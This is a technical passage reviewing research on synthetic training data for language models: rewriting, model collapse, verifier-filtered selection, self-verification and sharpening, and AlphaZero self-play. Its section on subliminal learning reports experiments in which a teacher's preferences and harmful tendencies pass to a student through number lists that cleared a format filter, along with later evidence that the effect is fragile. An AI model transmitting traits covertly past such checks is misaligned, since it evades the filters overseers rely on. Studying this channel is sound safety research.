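Format is part of the explanation. DatologyAI estimates that less than 3% of web text is conversational, though people mostly use language models in conversation. A rewritten page can keep the same facts and give the model practice in answering questions about them. When Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages as tables, each with a question and answer, the score on one reading-comprehension test rose by nearly 19 points, but the score fell on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They warn that some of the gain may come from the data resembling the tests rather than being better in general.

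When text is scarce, developers train on the same pages several times, and the benefit falls off after about four passes. A student model that has seen one sentence many times can predict it from its exact wording without learning to use the fact it contains. Rewriting changes the wording and often the direction in which the fact is recalled. If a page states that the Delphi method, a procedure for collecting expert opinion, came from the American military, a question about the method's origin makes the student produce that fact from the name alone. Kim and colleagues compare this to image recognition, where programmers blur training pictures so that a model learns the object and not the exact pixels.

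Generated text can also improve coverage by giving more space to facts the student has not yet learned. As Yu and Xiong updated their generator to suit the student, the share of its reformatted text that was mainly factual rose from 45% to 54%. Summaries also cover more facts in the same number of tokens. In *BeyondWeb*, plain summaries of web pages scored 46.7%, almost as high as Cosmopedia's much more expensive textbooks at 47.1%. Human text remains useful for coverage because generated text has a slightly narrower vocabulary. Kang and colleagues found that words missing from a training set caused high losses later, and that no single source contained them all.

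The last explanation is that the generator has learned things the student has not. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as their generator, which had trained on trillions of tokens, while the student had 200 million real ones. Even a faithful rewriting can pass on some of what a larger model has learned about language. In an experiment reported in *BeyondWeb*, researchers cut paragraphs in half, kept the second halves and had a model continue them. A student trained on these halves and their continuations scored as high as one trained on the full paragraphs. The paper notes that the generator may have added knowledge from its own training.

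Most of the evidence is against the idea that the student benefits mainly by learning from a stronger generator. If it did, stronger generators should produce better data. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion model and sometimes did worse. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit from going beyond 1 billion parameters for most prompts. Kim and colleagues kept the generator fixed and made the student five times larger, which should have left it with less to learn from the generator, yet the benefit grew. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved on a factual task by training on its own rewritings.

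A student model may learn more from generated text even when that text adds no new observation of the world. The data processing inequality allows this, because a student rarely learns everything in the human text it was trained on. Rewriting that text can help the student learn more of it, and a generator trained on other human text can pass on some of what that text contains.

Kim and colleagues also tested plain self-imitation, in which a model generates text from scratch and a new model of the same size trains on it. This improved a single student but barely changed the estimated limit on loss when the predictions of many models were averaged, which was 3.31 for models trained only on real text and 3.32 for self-trained models. Rewritings lowered the limit by at least 0.12, but an outside model generated them, so some of the difference may still be transfer from a teacher.

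### Model collapse

In all of these experiments, a student learns from a generator that learned mainly from people. If that student then generates the data for the next student, and so on, errors can build up. The resulting loss of accuracy and variety is called model collapse.

Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, and a very simple model learns the curve from the heights of 100 people by calculating their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The next model learns only from 100 heights drawn at random from the first model's curve, and each later model learns from its predecessor in the same way.

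The variance tends to shrink in every round. The 100 heights lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the variance measured from them is too small on average. If $v_t$ is the variance after round $t$ and $n$ is the number of samples, then

$$\mathbb{E}[v_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\mathbb{E}[v_t]$$

With 100 samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so after 100 rounds $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original variance is left. A typical run keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because a few runs happen to widen. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 in the variance estimate keeps the expected variance constant, but the typical run still falls to about 36%.

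Rare cases disappear fastest. On the original curve, about one person in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean height. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, fewer than one person in a million has a height that extreme. For a language model, the equivalent rare cases would be unusual facts, minority dialects and uncommon styles.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in language models. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, fine-tuned a new copy on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random tenth of the original text in every round, the models degraded much less.

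Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They pointed out that such experiments discard the earlier data at each generation, whereas in practice human text remains available and synthetic text is added to it. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows steadily with the number of rounds if new data replaces old. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times its value in the first round. In round $i$ the new batch is only $1/i$ of the pool, so its random errors add only $1/i^2$ as much to the total as those of the first round, and these terms have a finite sum. Their experiments with small language models and with image and molecule generators showed the same difference.

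The same change rescues the bell curve. Suppose each model adds 100 heights to the pool, and the next one learns from the whole pool, including the 100 real measurements. The expected variance, as a fraction of the true one, then has the limit

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{100\,k^2}\right) \approx 0.984$$

The expected loss is less than 2%, no matter how many rounds follow. But the pool never contains more information about human height than the first 100 people provided. If that sample had too many tall people, later rounds cannot correct it. Accumulation also requires training on a larger pool each round.

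Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". He thinks it happens mainly when one model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output, and he lists real data, varied teachers, removal of duplicates and strong filters as ways to avoid it. Large experiments by Kang and colleagues support him for a single round of rewriting, though they did not test repeated rounds. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that even 1% synthetic data could do harm, but they found no such damage from rewritten pages. They did see some of the predicted pattern with generated textbooks, which led to higher losses on many kinds of text, especially with small training budgets.

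A generator's output can also lack variety after a single round. When Niklaus and colleagues asked the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 for 10,000 mathematical problems, 7,619 began with the same word. SmolLM2, a model of the same size, used 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution, compared with 100% for Qwen 3. Models trained on SmolLM2's data still scored higher. The researchers attribute this to variety, though SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks.

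### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Generated text can also carry information about its generator that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists, without telling it about owls. When they asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. In a similar experiment, number lists from a teacher with harmful tendencies led the student to give harmful answers to ordinary questions.

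The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model, and so shared an initialisation, meaning the same starting weights. A short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in the model's outputs on number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

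$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about, and usually moves slightly towards it. If the two had started from different weights, $\Delta$ would have no particular meaning for the student. The calculation covers only one small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be after full training.

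Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and found the effect to be fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of the addition. With a wolf-loving teacher and a student based on Qwen2.5, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 9.1% at rank 4 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

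The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The student had trained with a prompt that introduced it as Qwen, and when Nief and colleagues removed that prompt for the test, the wolf's share fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. For other animals, applying the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. Their explanation may not extend to Cloud and colleagues' strongest results, which used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI does not publish how that service trains its models.

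Even a fragile effect matters for the difference between the two kinds of data. The filter in these experiments was strict and did not depend on the teacher's opinions, but it checked only the format. Many lists could pass, and the teacher's choice among them carried its preference to the student. The student's answers about animals changed, although the lists contained no information about wolves or owls.

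## What a check adds to generated data

In the owl experiment, the filter removed badly formatted lists, but the teacher's preference survived in the lists that passed. Stronger checks, such as a proof checker or a calculator, also separate the outputs that pass from those that fail, but leave the generator's habits unchanged in the ones that pass.

### Selection as conditioning

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe selection as a change of distribution. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the generator's probability of writing response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $w(x, y)$ be a weight, never negative, that depends on the verdict. The selected data then follow the distribution

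$$f_w(y \mid x) = \frac{f(y \mid x)\, w(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} f(y' \mid x)\, w(x, y')}$$

If the weight is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, this is the generator's distribution conditioned on passing, as already given for rejection sampling. If the weight is $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is a reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, it is the target distribution of reinforcement learning with that penalty.

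The weight multiplies the generator's probability, so a response that the generator never writes keeps a probability of zero, however good the check is. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is the number of attempts. If a model writes a valid proof once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts have a 0.1% chance of containing one, and even a perfect proof checker will usually have nothing to accept. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would produce about ten valid proofs in 1,000.

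Selection also changes the mix of questions. Suppose half the questions are easy sums that the model gets right 90% of the time, and half are hard sums it gets right 10% of the time. With one attempt at each, nine tenths of the accepted answers will be to easy sums. A developer can even this out by keeping the same number of accepted answers to each question, but questions that no attempt answered correctly will still be missing.

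The formula describes the data for one prompt in one round of selection. A network trained on that data may also improve on other prompts, which would give the next round new successes to select. Song and colleagues think practice on simple tasks could conceivably help with complex ones, but they did not see this in their experiments. Two of their models gained more than selection could explain, and the extra gain came from learning the required answer format.

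### How accurate the check has to be

A generator's output can contain many good answers that the generator cannot pick out. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, and a standard computation gives the correct ones. After 200,000 training examples, the transformer's answer was within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was within 1% in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was within 1% in only 19.2%.

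To find out how good a check must be to make use of such output, they analysed a simpler task, sorting points into two classes. The generator labels each point and is wrong with probability $p$. The verifier keeps a correctly labelled point with probability $\phi$ and a wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the points it keeps if

$$(1 - p)\,\phi > p\,\psi, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < p^\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

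Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this majority determines the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the kept points. The classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on every point if $p$ is below $p^\star$ and gives the opposite answer on every point if $p$ is above it, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 0% as $p$ crosses $p^\star$.

The breakdown point $p^\star$ therefore measures the verifier's quality. Without a check, $\psi$ equals $\phi$ and $p^\star$ is 1/2. With a perfect check, $p^\star$ is 1, so the generator only has to be right sometimes. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a $p^\star$ of 0.75, which is high enough for a generator that is wrong 70% of the time.

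The sharp jump depends on unlimited data. In simulations with limited data, performance changed gradually, and one weak verifier gave better results with about 10,000 accepted examples than with more. Yi and colleagues also object that the theory treats generated data as correct examples with some labels flipped, whereas a real generator's mistakes come from its structure.

Still, $p^\star$ predicted the results of two more realistic experiments well. In the first, the transformer labelled up to 10 million new matrices, and Feng and colleagues trained new transformers from scratch on the results. Without a check, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original training set, produced a worse model than the generator. With a perfect check, which kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled. They then weakened the check by letting some wrong answers through at random. With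 10 million examples, the new model became more accurate than the generator at a $p^\star$ of about 0.65, which means the check let through about 54% of the wrong answers.

The second experiment used news articles. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries, and had it summarise all of them. They then selected summaries in three ways and trained a new copy on each selection:

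- A comparison with the human-written summary, using a score called ROUGE-1 that counts shared words, worked best. A model trained on the best eighth of the generated summaries beat one trained on all the human-written ones.
- Selection by Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than the generator, did about as well as choosing at random.
- Selection by the generator itself, which kept the summaries it found most probable, produced a model slightly better than the generator.

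A more capable model is therefore not always a better verifier. Its judgements have to separate this particular generator's good answers from its bad ones, and $p^\star$ was lower for Llama-3 than for the generator's own selection. Self-selection succeeded with new information from outside the generator, since Feng and colleagues point out that it summarised many articles missing from its own training set. Selection changed which of those articles the new model saw.

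### Repeated rounds and a biased verifier

The theory of Feng and colleagues covers one round of selection. Yi and colleagues ask what happens when a model generates data, a verifier filters it, the model retrains on what is left, and the cycle repeats. Their model is linear regression, which predicts a number $y$ from a list of features $x$ using coefficients $\theta$. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts an example if

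$$|y - x^{\top}\theta_c| \le r\,\lVert x \rVert + \sigma_c$$

To pass, an answer must lie within a tolerance of the one the verifier's estimate would give. A smaller $r$ makes the check stricter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for random noise in the answers. The model in training receives only the verdicts, not $\theta_c$ itself.

One round of filtering has two effects. It discards extreme answers, which reduces the random error in the new estimate, and it pulls the estimate towards $\theta_c$, which adds the verifier's bias. If the first model learned from little real data, random error is its main problem, so even a somewhat biased verifier helps. Over many rounds the pull takes over. If $\hat\theta_k$ is the estimate after round $k$, Yi and colleagues prove that

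$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta_k - \theta_c \rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta_0 - \theta_c \rVert^2 + \text{sampling error}$$

for some $\rho$ below 1, where the sampling error vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The estimate ends at $\theta_c$, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center". A stricter check gets it there faster but does not change the destination.

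Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5 and the model starts at 8.8. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate and sampling error is negligible, the model moves to 9.65, 10.08, 10.29 and 10.39. Its error falls from 1.2 to 0.35 and then 0.08, but rises again to 0.29 and 0.39 as it approaches 0.5. A developer who stopped after two rounds would have a more accurate model than one who trusted the early trend and continued. The error can keep falling in every round only if the verifier is unbiased. Even then, removing it takes repeated rounds, because a single round leaves part of the first model's error however much data it uses.

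Yi and colleagues trained a generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A second network, the verifier, estimated how likely each generated image was to be real, and the strongest verifier had trained on 60,000 real images. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers kept the 10% of images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. With the strongest verifier, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching a best FID of 21.17. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker verifiers the gains stopped early or reversed, and without a filter the images deteriorated badly. Part of the remaining gap probably came from the filter, which rejected unusual digits more often because the generator drew them less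 well.

They also repeated the news task of Feng and colleagues over 15 rounds, with a different dataset, XSUM, and a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M. The model first trained on an eighth of the human-written summaries. In each round, it then summarised the articles and retrained on the eighth of its summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores. Its ROUGE-1 score on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the model retrained without this filter stayed near its starting score. The plateau fits the theory, but this experiment could hardly show a later decline, because they used ROUGE-1 both to select the training summaries and to evaluate the model.

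### When a stricter check does harm

Sheen and Zhou remove the verifier's bias to study strictness on its own. Their exact verifier accepts any answer within a threshold $\delta$ of the truth. The first model learns $d$ coefficients from $n$ real examples. It then generates $m$ answers, adding random noise of size $\sigma$ to its predictions, much as a language model samples at a higher or lower temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. If the accepted examples retrain all the coefficients, the remaining error is, up to constants and a factor close to 1 in the example below,

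$$\frac{d}{n}\min\!\left(1, \frac{\delta^4}{\sigma^4}\right) + \frac{d}{mp}\min(\delta^2, \sigma^2), \qquad p = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + d/n}}\right)$$

The first term is the error that remains from the model's original training. The second is new random error, because the number of accepted examples, roughly $mp$, is finite.

With $n = 1000$, $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the inherited squared error is about $d/n = 0.01$, so the model's predictions are typically off by 0.1. If the noise has size 1, the fraction of answers that pass, $p$, is about 0.1 (calculating it directly from the bell curve gives 8%). The ratio $\delta/\sigma$ is also 0.1, and multiplying by its fourth power reduces the inherited term by a factor of 10,000, from 0.01 to 0.000001. The second term is about $1/m$, so the developer needs about a million generated answers to make the new random error equally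 small.

With noise of size 0.05, the direct calculation gives a pass rate of about 63%. But $\delta/\sigma$ is now 2, so the minimum in the first term is 1 and the inherited error stays at about 0.01. The model learns almost nothing from the check, even though the check is as strict and accurate as before.

A single question shows why. Suppose the model's prediction is off by $b$, so that its noisy answers form a bell curve centred at a distance $b$ from the truth. If the noise is much larger than the threshold, the curve is almost flat across the narrow window of accepted answers, and these fall nearly evenly on both sides of the truth. Their average error is only

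$$b \times \frac{\delta^2}{3\sigma^2}$$

which is $b/300$ with noise of 1. Squaring it gives the fourth power in the formula. If the noise is small, the generator rarely writes anything far from its own prediction. The check then passes mainly questions on which the model was already nearly right, and the answers it accepts still lean towards the model's error. The check can correct the model only if the generator sometimes writes better answers than its usual one.

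When training updates only some of the coefficients and freezes the rest, as cheaper forms of fine-tuning do, a stricter check can make the model worse. Let $s$ be the number of coefficients that training updates. The errors in the $d - s$ frozen ones still affect every prediction, and to the coefficients in training they look like random noise of about $\sqrt{(d-s)/n}$. A tighter threshold cannot reduce this noise, but it does reduce the number of accepted examples. With large generation noise, the new random error is about

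$$\frac{s\,\delta\,\sigma}{m} + \frac{s\,\sigma\,(d - s)}{m\,n\,\delta}$$

The first part falls as $\delta$ gets smaller and the second rises, so the total is lowest near $\delta = \sqrt{(d-s)/n}$. If half the coefficients in the example are frozen, this value of $\delta$ is about 0.07. Tightening the threshold to 0.007 would discard nine tenths of the accepted examples and leave the noise from the frozen coefficients in the rest.

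Sheen and Zhou tested this on a real task, predicting people's ratings of how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. Test error was lowest at an intermediate threshold and an intermediate amount of noise. The intermediate threshold was best even when training updated all the coefficients, a case where the theory favours a strict check. They suggest that noise in the human ratings, which served as the true answers, may have affected this result.

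If a check stays the same over many rounds and its threshold is small compared with the noise, the inherited error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The drift that Yi and colleagues describe does not occur, because this verifier has no bias. But a lenient check on a repetitive generator removes little error per round. If the threshold is $k$ times the noise, with $k$ large, cutting the error by a fixed proportion takes on the order of $k^2$ rounds.

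### Models that check their own answers

Many developers let a model judge its own answers and train it on the ones it approves. Under the definitions used here, that data is generator-grounded, and the model's judgments add no information about the world. Such training can still work, because some answers are easier to recognise than to produce.

Song and colleagues call the benefit the generation-verification gap. If $J$ is average accuracy, $f$ the generator and $f_w$ the distribution after weighting by the verdicts of a model $g$, then

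$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

For example, if 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 50% of those it approves are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. They measured this gap for several families of models by drawing 128 answers to each question and having a model score each one. On school mathematics, the smallest models had no gap, even though some of their answers were right. When models explained their scores, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew with pretraining compute. When one model judged another, larger judges increased the gap and larger generators reduced it, because a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

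The task mattered as much as the size of the model, as these results for three Qwen-2 models show:

| Parameters | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap in points | Small sudoku: accuracy | Small sudoku: gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

A model needs the same fact to recognise the right answer to a trivia question as to produce it, so checking adds almost nothing. A completed sudoku is easy to check against the rules, but only the largest model's verdicts helped, and only about a quarter of the answers it selected were correct. A short program would check a grid perfectly for a model of any size, using almost no compute, and could pick out the 7-billion-parameter model's few correct solutions.

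The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school mathematics. This happened for models of every size tested, and the answers became less varied. A later paper, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), took the most common of a model's answers as its choice and measured a positive gap on three test sets.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a model can improve by using its own verdicts without gaining information. The process, which they call sharpening, moves the model's probability towards the responses it already rates highest. In their simplest version, the rating is the probability that the base model gives to the whole response. This is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the response with the highest probability can be extremely hard.

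A model can fail to produce its own most probable answer. Suppose it starts an answer with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After "B" it writes one continuation 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most probable next token starts with "A" and misses the 36% answer. Drawing several complete answers and keeping the most probable one would usually find it, and training on the result makes the model give that answer directly.

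How many samples this takes depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage. If $y^\star(x)$ is the base model's most probable response to prompt $x$, the coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's distribution. If the favourite response has a probability of 1 in 50 on every prompt, the coefficient is 50. They prove that any method which only samples from the base model and scores the samples needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this coefficient, and that filtering followed by fine-tuning comes close to the best possible. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this requirement under some assumptions. But the target is still the base model's own favourite response, so exploration makes the search cheaper and adds no knowledge.

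Sharpening helps if the model's most probable response is right. One version raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to a wrong answer and 40% to the right one. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer rises to 69%, and with $\beta = 0.1$, to 99%. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat picking the most probable token at each step, so the models' most probable answers were often good on those tasks.

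He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared methods that reward a model for confidence or for agreement among its own answers, and showed theoretically that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution. In their main experiments, performance first rose and then fell, and the timing depended more on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness than on the details of the method. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse. Rewards from tasks where checking is easier than solving gave sustained improvement, though they call this evidence preliminary.

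### When the verifier is a better model

None of these results requires the verifier to be a program or a measurement. Yi and colleagues count "a better model" as an external verifier, Feng and colleagues allow the verifier to be another trained model, and Sheen and Zhou list the judgement of a more capable language model among practical checks. Under the theorems, sufficiently accurate verdicts prevent collapse regardless of how the verifier came to be accurate.

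Whether a check can take a student model past human text depends on where the judge's accuracy comes from. A judge that learned about the world only from the human record can repair what the student failed to learn, but by the data processing inequality it cannot take the student past that record. In Yi and colleagues' model, the student then converges over repeated rounds to what the judge has learned, including its mistakes.

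The experiments with checks differ in this respect. The MNIST verifier had trained on up to 60,000 images of human handwriting, and its verdicts gave a generator trained on 500 images some of what the verifier had learned. The generator thus learned from the human data indirectly, and after 40 rounds it still did worse than a generator trained on the images directly. In both news experiments, the best check rewarded summaries for sharing words with human-written ones. Because this check was independent of the generator, the summaries it selected count as verifier-grounded, even though it selected them for resembling human text. He and colleagues similarly classify a reward for correctly predicting the next token of ordinary text as external, although predicting that token is also the aim of pretraining.

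Only the eigenvalue experiment used a check that did not depend on what people had written about the answers. Matrix arithmetic determines which answers are right, so the check would have rejected a wrong one even if every available text and model had given it.

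## Game outcomes and proof checkers: AlphaZero and AlphaProof

The check in the eigenvalue experiment was a computation with one right answer. The rules of a board game likewise determine the result of a finished game, and a finished formal proof is either valid or not. Google DeepMind used these two kinds of check to train AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, and AlphaProof, which learned to write mathematical proofs that Lean accepts.

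### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players place stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points and compete for territory. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), scientists found no rules of thumb that worked well for the game, so programs had to learn it from recorded games or from self-play, in which a program plays both sides. The first AlphaGo (Silver et al., 2016) did both. One network learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. Another learned to predict the winners of self-play games. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016.

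*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and trained only on self-play, without human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the AlphaGo version that had defeated Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then simplified the method and applied it to chess, shogi and Go under the name AlphaZero.

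### One cycle of self-play

AlphaZero has a single neural network. Given a position $s$, it produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player to move. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which uses the network to examine possible continuations and produces a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
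2. It picks a move according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program stores every position of the game with its $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $z$.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs for the stored positions move closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $z$. The updated network then plays the next games.

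The loss for one position is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.4 and the player went on to lose, the term is $(-1 - 0.4)^2 = 1.96$. A prediction of −0.8 would give 0.04. The middle term is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the network's. The last term penalizes large weights, which helps stop the network from fitting chance features of particular games.

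Training towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ improves the network only if the search chooses better moves than the network does alone. Each simulation in the search starts from the current position and follows the moves with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$ until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the averages for the moves that led there. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, and

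$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the network's own probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ counts earlier visits and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant. Moves that the network rates as probable get the first visits. Since $U$ shrinks with every visit, a move keeps attracting visits only if the positions after it turn out well. The final $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ depends on how often the search visited each move.

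Suppose the network gives 80% to taking a pawn with a knight and 20% to a quiet move, because it has overlooked that the opponent can recapture the knight. The search plays the capture out and reaches positions where the knight is already gone, which are much easier to judge. If the capture averages −0.5 and the quiet move averages 0.3, a search with 800 simulations and a constant of 1 visits the capture about 27 times and the quiet move about 773 times. The training target for the capture is therefore about 3%, compared with the network's 80%. The cross-entropy for this position is 1.56, and it falls to 0.15 if the network learns to match the search.

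Looking ahead helps for other reasons too. When a simulation reaches checkmate, the rules replace the network's estimate with the exact result. The search also averages over many positions, so some of the network's errors cancel. Silver and colleagues gave the fully trained AlphaGo Zero network an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 when it used search. A lead of 200 points on this scale means a 75% chance of winning.

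The cross-entropy term is the imitation loss used to train language models, except that the network imitates the search instead of human writers. In this respect, AlphaZero's network is the student in on-policy distillation, and its teacher is the same network given more time to compute, so the teacher improves as the student does.

The game result $z$ keeps the network from training only on its own evaluations. Suppose the network wrongly values a bishop above a queen. The search evaluates most positions with that same network, so for a while $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ may favour trading queens for bishops, and that part of the data will contain the error. But players who make such trades lose more often, and $z$ records those losses under the rules of the game. Training on these results corrects the network's values, which in turn corrects the search. However, the rules determine only who won the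 game. A player may win from a bad position because the opponent blundered, so $z$ becomes a better guide to the position as both sides improve.

### Better predictions and better play

To compare self-play with imitation directly, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. They tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

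| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training. The paper is inconsistent about which network predicted winners better. It describes the human-trained network as better in the text, but the self-play network has lower errors in the table.

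Most KGS games are played by amateurs, so this comparison does not show how well a program could have played by imitating the best players. AlphaGo Master, a stronger opponent, used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online, but lost to the larger version of AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also kept handcrafted features from earlier versions of AlphaGo, so starting from human games may not be why it lost.

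AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, but it still chose the professional's move about half the time. Silver and colleagues found that it rediscovered several standard corner sequences during training and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It learned ladders late, although people learn this capturing pattern among their first lessons. Silver and colleagues also report that AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human chess openings on its own. Behaviour that looks human can therefore arise without imitation when people and a program face the same problem.

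AlphaZero trained on 44 million chess games in nine hours, using thousands of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs). In a 100-game match with Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Both sides had a fixed minute per move, and Stockfish had only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions, so the margin depends partly on these settings. Volunteers later built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses the same method.

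### What people supplied, and why it worked

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game but no human games. The program used the rules to find legal moves, work out the position after each one and score finished games. The designers also chose how to encode the board as a stack of grids, set a maximum game length, and scaled the random noise that encourages new moves to the number of legal moves in each game. AlphaGo Zero's designers also built in the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections.

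The network's design also mattered. Silver and colleagues compared designs by training each on the same set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo's older architecture with one from image recognition added more than 600 Elo points, and combining move prediction and evaluation in one network added around 600 more. The method was made possible by human work on learning algorithms and neural networks, though none of this knowledge specified which moves were good.

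The method also depends on features of board games that many other tasks lack, such as a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds for each move, using the rules to compute the exact consequences of every simulated move. A doctor cannot try 1,600 courses of treatment on a patient before choosing one. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of the game to use in search, but it still needed the results of real games.

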